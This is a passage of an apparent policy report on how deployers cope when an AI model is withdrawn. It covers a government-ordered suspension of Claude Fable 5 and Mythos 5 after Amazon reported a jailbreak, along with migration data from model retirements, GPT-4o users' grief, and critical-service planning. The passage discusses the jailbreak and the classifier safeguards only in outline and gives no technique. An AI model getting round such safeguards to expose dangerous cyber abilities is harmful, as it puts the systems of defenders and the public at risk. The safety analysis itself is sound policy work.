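| Software | A payment program under licence | The licence does not extend to a new owner |
| Cloud contract | A host under New York law, costing €6 million a year | The host ends the contract when the bank enters resolution |
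| Subcontractor | A firm in a third country that stores the encryption keys | The bank cannot read its own data |

The contract record gives the host's notice period as three months, and the bank estimates that moving to another host would take nine. If the host gave notice on the first day of the resolution, the bank would have no host for six months, even though the payment software and the data centre would still work.

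The host refuses the bank's request for resolution-resilient terms. The bank tells the host about the authority's powers, finds that it cannot move the service in advance, and sets aside €3 million, the minimum of six months' cost. If the host promises in return to continue the service for six months, three months of the nine-month migration remain uncovered. The bank could cover them by setting aside €4.5 million in return for a nine-month promise, or by doing enough of the migration in advance to cut the remaining work to six months.

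Besides the cloud contract, the bank has to plan for the service company, the engineers and the host's subcontractor. If the service company has fixed overheads of €40 million a year, all for services to the group, it needs at least €20 million that it can access quickly. The engineers need a retention plan, or an agreement that lets them keep working on payments after the trading arm is sold. The service also depends on the subcontractor that stores the keys, with which the bank has no contract, so the bank has to persuade the host to include suitable terms in the subcontract or arrange to hold a copy of the keys itself.

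### The assumption that the service is safe

Throughout this work, authorities assume that the service is as good after the bank fails as it was before. The supplier must continue as long as the bank pays and meets its other obligations, and nobody has to check whether continuing is a good idea. The SRB tells banks to plan for events such as the sale of a business, a supplier ending its contract and key staff leaving. Even the new expectations about digital risk concern services that may break down or become inaccessible.

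The assumption is reasonable for a bank that has run out of capital, but not for an AI model that a provider has switched off because it considers the model dangerous. Advance payment, retention plans and temporary agreements would then help keep a hazard running. The ban on ending a contract would not help the deployer either. It stops a supplier from leaving because its customer is failing, whereas the provider would be withdrawing the model because of what the model might do.

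## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer on the evening of Friday 12 June, after an order from the US government. It returned on 1 July, having been offline about six times as long as it had been on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

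Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was the public version and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block the ones that look dangerous. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

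### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, while testing Fable 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies also complained to senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

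The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had earlier refused a request to take the models down voluntarily within 24 hours.

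The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Both models were off by about 10 pm, roughly nine hours after the 1 pm call and four and a half hours after the order. Customers had at most four and a half hours' notice, and only if they were reading the news that Friday evening.

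The order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's internal tools may send requests to a model on behalf of staff who never log in to it. Anthropic would have needed its customers, and the cloud companies that resell its models, to screen their own users. It could remove a single organisation from the Mythos list much more easily. A few weeks earlier, according to a source close to Anthropic, it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request.

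### What customers had left

All of Anthropic's other models kept running. The Estonian technology site am.ee relays the notice to developers in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). According to the notice, new sessions in Claude's own products would run on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already under way on Fable 5 would end in an error.

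Developers who used Fable 5 through the API had to do more than people using the chat application, who could start a new conversation and carry on. The developers' requests failed, and Anthropic advised them to move to other models. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, the error message directed them to Opus 4.8, but a program can't follow that advice unless somebody has written it to. If a shop's chat window called Fable 5 by name, it stopped working until a programmer changed the model name or an existing fallback took over.

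Companies that offer Anthropic's models to their own users quickly passed on the suspension. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June and kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 available. Vercel, which offers developers many models through one connection, also cut off all its users' access to Fable 5 and wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return. Netlify, which runs a rival service, warned on 13 June in *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) that requests to the model would fail until Anthropic restored access.

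It is hard to tell whether the move strained Opus 4.8. Displaced users might have caused the 42 minutes of elevated errors on 17 June recorded in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a 43-minute episode on 6 June, before Fable 5 was released. Several Claude models had errors again on 23 June, and The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) found no published explanation of the cause. Nothing public connects any of these errors to the suspension.

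Some consumers had paid for a subscription largely to use Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June.

### Public bodies and cyber defenders

The best-documented loss of access at a public body was at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that parts of the agency had lost the model. The NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. One of the two people thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The NSA had itself been pressing for emergency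 export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report recounted by Herrera and Nolan.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a weaker example because the export controls made it harder for the agency to get Mythos but did not take away a tool it was using. ENISA had not obtained Mythos by early June and was negotiating with Anthropic on 18 June, according to Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (2026).

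Cyber defenders responded mainly by protesting. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including the chief executive of Sophos and the head of information security at Zoom. They argued that defenders were losing good tools while attackers kept theirs. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and are beyond the reach of US export controls.

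These policy arguments do not show that the signatories' own work stopped. Fable 5's safeguards were so strict about security questions that, according to the letter, they were a source of jokes on launch day. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, pointed out that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway. The Glasswing partners had the most to lose.

There is even less evidence about ordinary businesses. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* describes thousands of businesses and countless workflows coming to a halt, but it names no firm that had an outage. It interviews Chandrakant Agrawal, an executive at the Indian software company AppSquadz, who speaks in general terms about what can happen when a company redesigns its processes around one model. Some firms may have had trouble without saying so, since few companies like to announce that a product broke.

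### Was the bypass dangerous?

Officials objected to both the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first refused to treat the report as a real issue. An official said the order singled out Anthropic because the administration believed other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the government first so it could protect national security systems.

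The worry is understandable. A model has to find a flaw in a program before it can repair it, so an attacker who gets the repair also learns where the flaw is. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model, a hole in Fable 5's safeguards might in principle have let the public use the more dangerous abilities. But the government never published the order or any specific security finding, so its case is hard to assess.

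Anthropic replied that this particular weakness had exposed nothing important, and its statement of 12 June described the results as a small number of minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

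Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. In *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), she argued that repairing faulty code and testing the repair is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed flaw without making the model worse at defence.

In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a contradiction in Anthropic presenting the model as exceptionally dangerous and then defending itself by saying that other public models could do the same things. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak opened only a small part of what the model can do. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and says Amazon's technique falls within that margin. Comparing Fable 5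 with weaker models is a fair test of that claim.

Anthropic has the better argument about this technique on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. Showing that one jailbreak is harmless also does not rule out a worse one. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A government might reasonably want a model offline for a few days while it checks. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials asked.

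### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. The government then reopened access in stages.

| Date | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 9 June | The public could use Fable 5, and selected Glasswing partners Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
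| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in *Policy Pulse*, 2026). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed off for four more days, because the government could name the organisations getting Mythos 5 but not the users of Fable 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. It also had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, and promised only to do so as quickly as possible.

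The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, and that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how often. Even a low rate of false alarms matters because attacks are rare. If developers sent a million coding requests a day and 100 of them used the technique, a classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the behaviour, but right that blocking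 it would hinder defenders and programmers.

Customers therefore got back the same model with more interruptions. When the classifier blocks a request in Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API have to set up a substitute model themselves, according to Anthropic's later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to list substitute models in advance because ordinary coding work might set off the classifiers. Companies that had tested their products on Fable 5 in the first three days had good reason to test them again.

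Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this the government demanded and how much Anthropic volunteered.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover them. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. An agreed scale might have let the two sides discuss the technique's severity on 12 June, rather than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

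### Three days and hundreds of millions of people

When Anthropic objected to the order, it referred to "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester said it thought substantial disruption to businesses was unlikely because most had not had time to build Fable 5 into their products.

Anthropic's figure is best read as the number of people who could have used the model, not the number who did or who had come to need it. GitHub, for instance, was introducing Fable 5 to Copilot gradually. It was off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to enable it and accept that Anthropic would keep their data for up to 30 days. Many had probably not done so by Friday. A large number of users alone would not make a bank's service critical either.

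Forrester's conclusion is its analysts' judgement, not a survey result, but it fits the lack of named businesses with serious outages. There may have been exceptions. Greenberg Traurig warns that some companies' software automatically adopts the newest model, so they could have depended on Fable 5 within hours of its release without anyone choosing to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the loss "deeply jarring" for early adopters, but people rarely reorganise their work around something they have had for three days.

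### What the case can show about a model in use for a year

Some of what happened didn't depend on how long Fable 5 had been available, and would probably happen to an established model too. A government could order the model's withdrawal at the end of a working week, and a provider that couldn't separate the users covered by the order from the rest would have to cut off everyone. Requests from other companies' software would fail immediately.

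Going back was easy because so little time had passed. Most customers had been using Opus 4.8 or another model on Monday 8 June, and by Saturday they could use it again with the same instructions and tests. Staff had little time to forget how the old arrangement worked. After a year, the earlier model might have been retired, and its replacement would have had to handle all the work that had built up in the meantime.

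If each workflow on Fable 5 needed two days of testing before it could move to another model, a company with one workflow and one tester would need two days. A company with forty workflows and four testers would need 20 working days, longer than the 12 days Fable 5 was unavailable. Greenberg Traurig's list of things to check before switching includes promises to customers, data-handling rules and industry-specific requirements, which suggests that two days would be optimistic for a bank or a hospital.

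The June order also did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers did not have to change providers. If a model is suspended after a year in use, the obvious replacement is probably a newer one from the same provider, which may share the weakness that led to the suspension. An order could then remove both, which would test customers' ability to change providers.

Some Glasswing partners came closest to longer use, having worked with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, since April. Two months is long enough to start relying on a tool that finds security flaws. But the reports about the NSA focus on who lost access and give little detail about which jobs stopped, and some NSA analysts may have gone back to the older version.

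## How quickly can users move to another model?

Moving to another model is harder for people who have relied on one for a year or more than it was for Fable 5's customers. The best evidence about these long-term users comes from model retirements, which are a fairly easy case because the provider usually has a recommended replacement already running.

### What programmers did when their model retired

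In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University measured how open-source programmers reacted when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. These programmers publish their code on GitHub, which stores each change as a dated "commit" with a short message. Kim searched the messages from 2024 to September 2026 for the names of retired models alongside words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

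Kim could match 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement, and 3,933 of them concerned models that had already shut down. Two graduate researchers then read a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% actually moved away from the retired model. The others updated a list of models, moved to the model, or only mentioned its name. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so they made migrations look earlier than they were. Kim found that 72% of the commits came after the shutdown date, and correcting for false matches raised the estimate to 82%, plus or minus two or three points.

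The median move came 39 days after the shutdown and about five months after the announcement. Of the moves made after the shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

The paper's abstract describes these late movers as people whose applications had already started failing, but the two readers' labels support a weaker claim. Of the genuine moves made after a shutdown, they classed 40% as repairs to something broken, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Roughly a third of all moves (40% of 82%) therefore appear to have been late repairs, though some programmers may have fixed a broken product without saying so. In one application the failure was easy to miss, because it identified every dog as a golden retriever after its model disappeared.

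Kim could see only public code. Companies with paying customers have more reason than hobbyists to watch for shutdown notices, so they may be late less often. Within the sample, though, popularity as measured by GitHub stars made no difference. After Kim removed projects that merely list or route to models, about 82% of moves were late both in projects with no stars and in those with at least 100. The search also missed people who switched without naming the old model and people who never switched.

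Experience helped a little. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement were late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones, but their median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

### Two months' notice or a year

Programmers who had longer notice were less often late to switch, though the pattern is inconsistent. These are some of the retirements Kim compared, and the shares are not corrected for false matches.

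| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of moving late by roughly three quarters. By that estimate, if nine in ten programmers move late with 60 days' notice, about seven in ten would move late with 163 days' notice.

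The striking contrast between 60 days' notice and a year's depends on a single case, the Assistants API. This was an interface for building assistants, so leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have encouraged people to plan. Without that case, the gain from longer notice is modest. The average late share was 89% across Kim's six Anthropic retirements, which had two to four months' notice, and 77% across the five OpenAI retirements with six to eight months' notice.

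Users may react little to a shutdown date that moves. Google gave its Gemini 2.0 Flash models an "earliest" shutdown date, then a firm one of 31 March 2026, and then postponed it to 1 June. A steady 23 to 29 programmers a week left the models throughout, with no rush at either date. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, fixes arrived at 25 times their earlier rate. Kim cannot tell whether the sampled Gemini users simply depended less on the model.

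### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models, which it releases for early trials, may get only about two weeks. OpenAI may give less notice in any of these cases if it has safety or compliance concerns. In an older copy of its *Deprecations* page, it offered customers "as much notice as reasonably possible" when this happens.

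OpenAI met the six-month minimum with GPT-5, announcing on 11 June 2026 that it would remove the model from the API on 11 December. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. Both models appear to be generally available, and OpenAI's listing does not explain the shorter period. On 30 October, a user of the OpenAI Developer Community forum started a thread complaining of a shutdown "without required notice".

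Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model. According to its *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. An earlier version of that document promised at least six months' notice, and Claude 3 Opus, which retired in January 2026, got slightly more than that.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, normally a year after release. Customers can use these dates to plan well over 60 days ahead. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 October 2026, so by December its users could receive a 60-day notice at any time. The date for Fable 5 is 9 June 2027, but these dates concern retirement and did not protect anyone from the suspension.

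On its cloud platform, Google announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and it stops new customers from using the old model a month before that date. Preview models get at least two weeks' notice, according to Kim's summary of Google's policy. Notice can also be short for other models. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog, lists a notice on 15 June 2026 that several image models would shut down on 17 August, nine weeks later.

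Google has also started to use automatic routing. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* describes an announcement of 1 December 2026 that covers some Gemini 2.5 models and adds that existing integrations may continue working. If a provider redirects requests to a successor, the program keeps running, but on a model the deployer has not tested, and wrong answers are harder to notice than an error message.

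A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Anthropic emails customers using a retiring model through its own API, but tells those using it through a cloud platform to look up the date themselves, because Amazon and Google set some of the schedules. Kim found programmers who learned of a retirement from an error message, and points out that the email goes to the wrong person if a contractor set up the account. Companies that build services on these models have to pass the warning on to their own customers. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation service that their automated tasks would fail unless they replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in each one.

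### Small edits and large ones

The edit needed to switch models is tiny for most applications. Kim sorted the projects by how they used the model. "Prompt-only" applications send the model text and use the reply. Agents let the model call other programs. Retrieval applications search a store of documents and give the model what they find. Fine-tuned applications use a version of the model that the deployer has trained further on its own examples.

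| Type of application | Share of moves | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The last row covers only 62 projects. Among the moves that the two readers confirmed, the three heavier types each needed between 224 and 411 lines. The claim that they take far more work than prompt-only applications is safer than any ranking of the three. Programmers with heavier applications did not start much earlier. Before correction, between 58% and 73% of moves in each type were late.

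The number of lines changed is a poor measure of how long a move takes. A programmer can change six lines in ten minutes and then need weeks to find out whether the new model handles complaints or contracts as well as the old one. Few programmers seem to have checked, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mention any kind of evaluation or test suite. In 94% of the moves, the source code changed, usually because the model's name was written directly into it.

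Sometimes changing the model name in a program does not work. Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. A program that still sends this setting to that version gets an error instead of an answer.

Fine-tuned models carry a further risk because they stop working when their base model is withdrawn. OpenAI is also closing self-service fine-tuning to existing customers on 6 January 2027. A company whose fine-tuned GPT-4o stops working eight days later would have to start training any replacement on OpenAI's service before 6 January. After that, it would need another platform or a different method.

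### Why a document search has to start again

The retrieval applications often depend on a second kind of model, called an embedding model. It turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Passages with similar meanings get nearby positions. The application computes and stores a position for every document in advance. When somebody asks a question, it computes the question's position with the same model and fetches the closest documents.

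Embedding models represent text as lists of numbers, and each model does this differently, so a deployer that switches models has to run every stored document through the new one before search works again. Suppose the lists have only two numbers instead of hundreds, and the old model puts a passage about refunds at (0.9, 0.1) and one about deliveries at (0.1, 0.9). The new model might put a question about refunds at (0.2, 0.8). If the application compares this with the stored positions, it fetches the passage about deliveries. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the application cannot compare them at all.

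To rebuild its search index with a new model, a company with ten million passages of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) must process five billion tokens, which takes about three and a half days at a million tokens a minute. With notice, the company can do this while the old index still answers questions. Without notice, it cannot compute the position of a new question in the old index, so its search stops until enough of the archive is ready. The company also needs the original text, because it cannot reliably recover the documents from the stored numbers.

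This probably matters more for retirements and business failures than for suspensions. An embedding model produces only numbers, so it is hard to think of a danger that would lead a government to switch one off overnight. Users still worry about losing one. The forum post *Deprecation notice*, which shared OpenAI's list of shutdowns for 2026, has a correction near the top saying that the embedding model text-embedding-3-small was not being retired.

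### How much a second provider helps

Programmers rarely leave the company that retired their model. Of the 2,236 commits in Kim's data that named the new model, 8% switched to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Programmers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. Staying is sensible after a retirement, because the same provider's newer model is usually the closest match. But it also means few of them had practised switching providers, which they would need to do if a suspension covered everything their provider sells.

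One common precaution is an abstraction layer, software that sits between an application and its models so that the programmer can change supplier in one place. Only about 3% of the moves occurred in projects that already had one. Those projects were late 70% of the time, compared with 72% for projects without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller but not earlier. Kim's medians do not show a smaller repair. Projects with a layer added 20 lines and those without added 8, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to use a layer. The conclusion about timing is easier to accept, because a layer does nothing until somebody notices the shutdown and chooses another model.

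A second provider also has to be working when the first one isn't. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had overlapping outages. An office that used ChatGPT and kept Claude in reserve may have had neither for a while.

How serious such overlaps are depends on whether they are coincidences. If two providers were each down for 40 hours a year at unrelated times, both would be down together for about 11 minutes a year on average. A single shared outage of one hour would equal more than five years of that expected overlap. One day of overlapping outages doesn't prove that the services have a common weakness, but it is a reason not to estimate their joint downtime by multiplying the two failure rates, especially as users who lose one chatbot tend to switch to another and may slow it down. Bank regulators likewise worry about estimates of substitutability that hold only when one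 bank fails alone.

The overlap lasted for part of a day, so it is weak evidence about a withdrawal that lasts for weeks. A deployer that can wait out an outage may still need a second provider for a suspension.

A provider can also cut off one customer while still serving everyone else. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. After SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. That would give Cursor 76 days' notice, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum for retiring a model but much shorter than OpenAI's own six months.

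Cursor's users were in a better position than most people who lose a model. They could switch to another model in the same editor, or move to a different editor and keep using OpenAI's models. But many companies rely on services like Cursor for the choice of models, and that choice lasts only as long as each provider is willing to do business with the service.

### GPT-4o's two removals

So far the users have been programmers who wanted the same work done by something else. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o wanted GPT-4o.

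OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o the same day. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

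The second removal came with 15 days' notice. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. People who talked to the model for company had only those 15 days, less time than business customers or developers got. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. VentureBeat reported that developers who used the chat version through the API had about three months to move.

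OpenAI said 0.1% of its users used GPT-4o daily, a share Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. One of these users wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

### What the Keep4o users wanted

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, independent researcher Yiwen Wu studied the protest using 61,846 public X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. The model rated 57,419 posts clear enough to classify.

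About 40% of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of those posts, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way the model talked, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11% cited help with work, study or creative projects. A post could count towards two reasons.

In about 46% of the posts that made demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42%, they wanted the model back or opposed its removal, and in around 1% they asked for compensation or a similar remedy. Only 2% of all the classified posts were mainly about switching to something else.

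Wu's sample consists of people who had joined a campaign, so it cannot show what most GPT-4o users thought. It averages almost ten posts per account, so active members count several times. When sorting 200 posts, one human and a panel of five models agreed moderately well about the reasons, but nobody has yet run the same tests on the demands. The broad result, that a newer and more capable model was not a substitute for these users, is still believable because the categories that matter most are large.

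### What happens in companion communities

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions across many services, compiling 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI that people used as a companion. In eleven, the company removed a service, character or model entirely. In others, it kept the companion but restricted it, as when Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then ended such chat for them. Safety or regulation was the most common reason, behind 15 of the 30 events.

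For 19 of the events, the researchers had enough material to measure the reaction on Reddit. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the services, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. Software trained on earlier Reddit posts estimated the share of each day's messages that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and the researchers measured grief with a word list. They compared the level after each event with the earlier trend, and used three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for changes in the general mood.

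After an average event, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The absolute increases are small. For example, if 2% of messages expressed anxiety before an event, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

When an event took away something the relationship depended on, the odds of suicidal expression just afterwards were about 46% higher, relative to the earlier trend, than after other events. When the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or temporary access to the old version, the odds that a message expressed loneliness were about 49% higher than when it did, again relative to the earlier trend. Do and colleagues found that communicating clearly in advance had much less effect. Poor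 communication made no measurable difference on the day, though depression then followed a worse course. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which warning people before ending a conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss.

The reactions seem to fade. The rise in stress shrank at a rate that would cancel it in about 15 days, roughly as long as the researchers watched, but that rate is uncertain. The study measured a community's language and did not follow or diagnose individuals. Its software was trained on posts from support groups, so it might also react to a user who writes that a chatbot has "died". Most events were included only if users had complained about them, so the average may overstate how strongly people react to changes in general.

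Even so, the finding about practical help is useful when a company withdraws a companion because it is dangerous. The company can't safely restore the old version, but it can still let people download their conversations, refund them and direct them to support. Companies offered any such help in only 8 of the 30 events.

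## Which uses of AI models would count as critical?

The people who grieved for GPT-4o lost something that no newer model gave them. A bank regulator would probably still not call the chatbot critical, because removing it did not delay anyone else's wages, medical care or benefits. Losing a model could cause such delays at a hospital, bank or government office, depending on what the organisation does for outsiders and whether it can carry on without the model.

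### Applying the bank test to a model

The three steps of the bank test also apply to AI if the function is the organisation's own service, such as a diagnosis, a payment or a decision on a benefit claim. The model is at most a critical shared service that supports this function.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) also starts from the service when assessing financial firms. Rules about trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, cover whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. A firm can meet these requirements and still be unable to serve its customers if the system becomes unavailable.

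Emergency care is a critical function whether or not doctors use AI, and a shop's chat window doesn't become critical by running on the most advanced model available. The search for substitutes is wider than in banking because it covers both rival organisations and anything that could replace the model within the same organisation, whether another model, simpler software or people. The final step is to assess how much of a sector's work runs on the same model, whereas in banking it is to assess how important one bank is.

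Shelby sorts AI systems by what would happen if the firm lost them. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, "degradable" if it could fall back on staff or simpler software within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if the service would stop without it. The worst case is an irreducible system behind an important service. These classes don't account for how long a fallback can last, which matters a great deal in a suspension because staff who can cover for a model for a day may not manage it for a month.

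### Clinics and benefit offices

A clinic might use one model to draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations and another to read patients' messages and put the urgent ones first. If the first model is withdrawn, doctors have to type their own notes, so they see fewer patients or work later. The harm builds up over weeks as appointments are delayed.

If a clinic loses the model that sorts its patient messages, a message about chest pain may wait behind 300 requests for repeat prescriptions, and the patient could be harmed within hours. But a nurse taking a minute per message could read all 300 in five hours, and the clinic could ask patients with urgent symptoms to phone. Sorting is more urgent than note-taking but easier to cover for a few days. Over several weeks, covering for either depends on whether the clinic has staff to spare.

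In a benefits office, a model might summarise the evidence in each claim and draft the decision letter. If the model were withdrawn, payments to existing claimants would continue, because another system makes them, but new claims would be delayed. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each week and staff can decide all of them with the model but only 700 without it. After eight weeks the backlog would be 2,400 claims, and a new claimant would wait about three and a half weeks longer, which is serious for someone with no savings.

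Restoring the model would not clear that backlog, because the office would again decide only as many claims as arrived. If it found the staff to decide 1,100 a week, it would need another 24 weeks to catch up.

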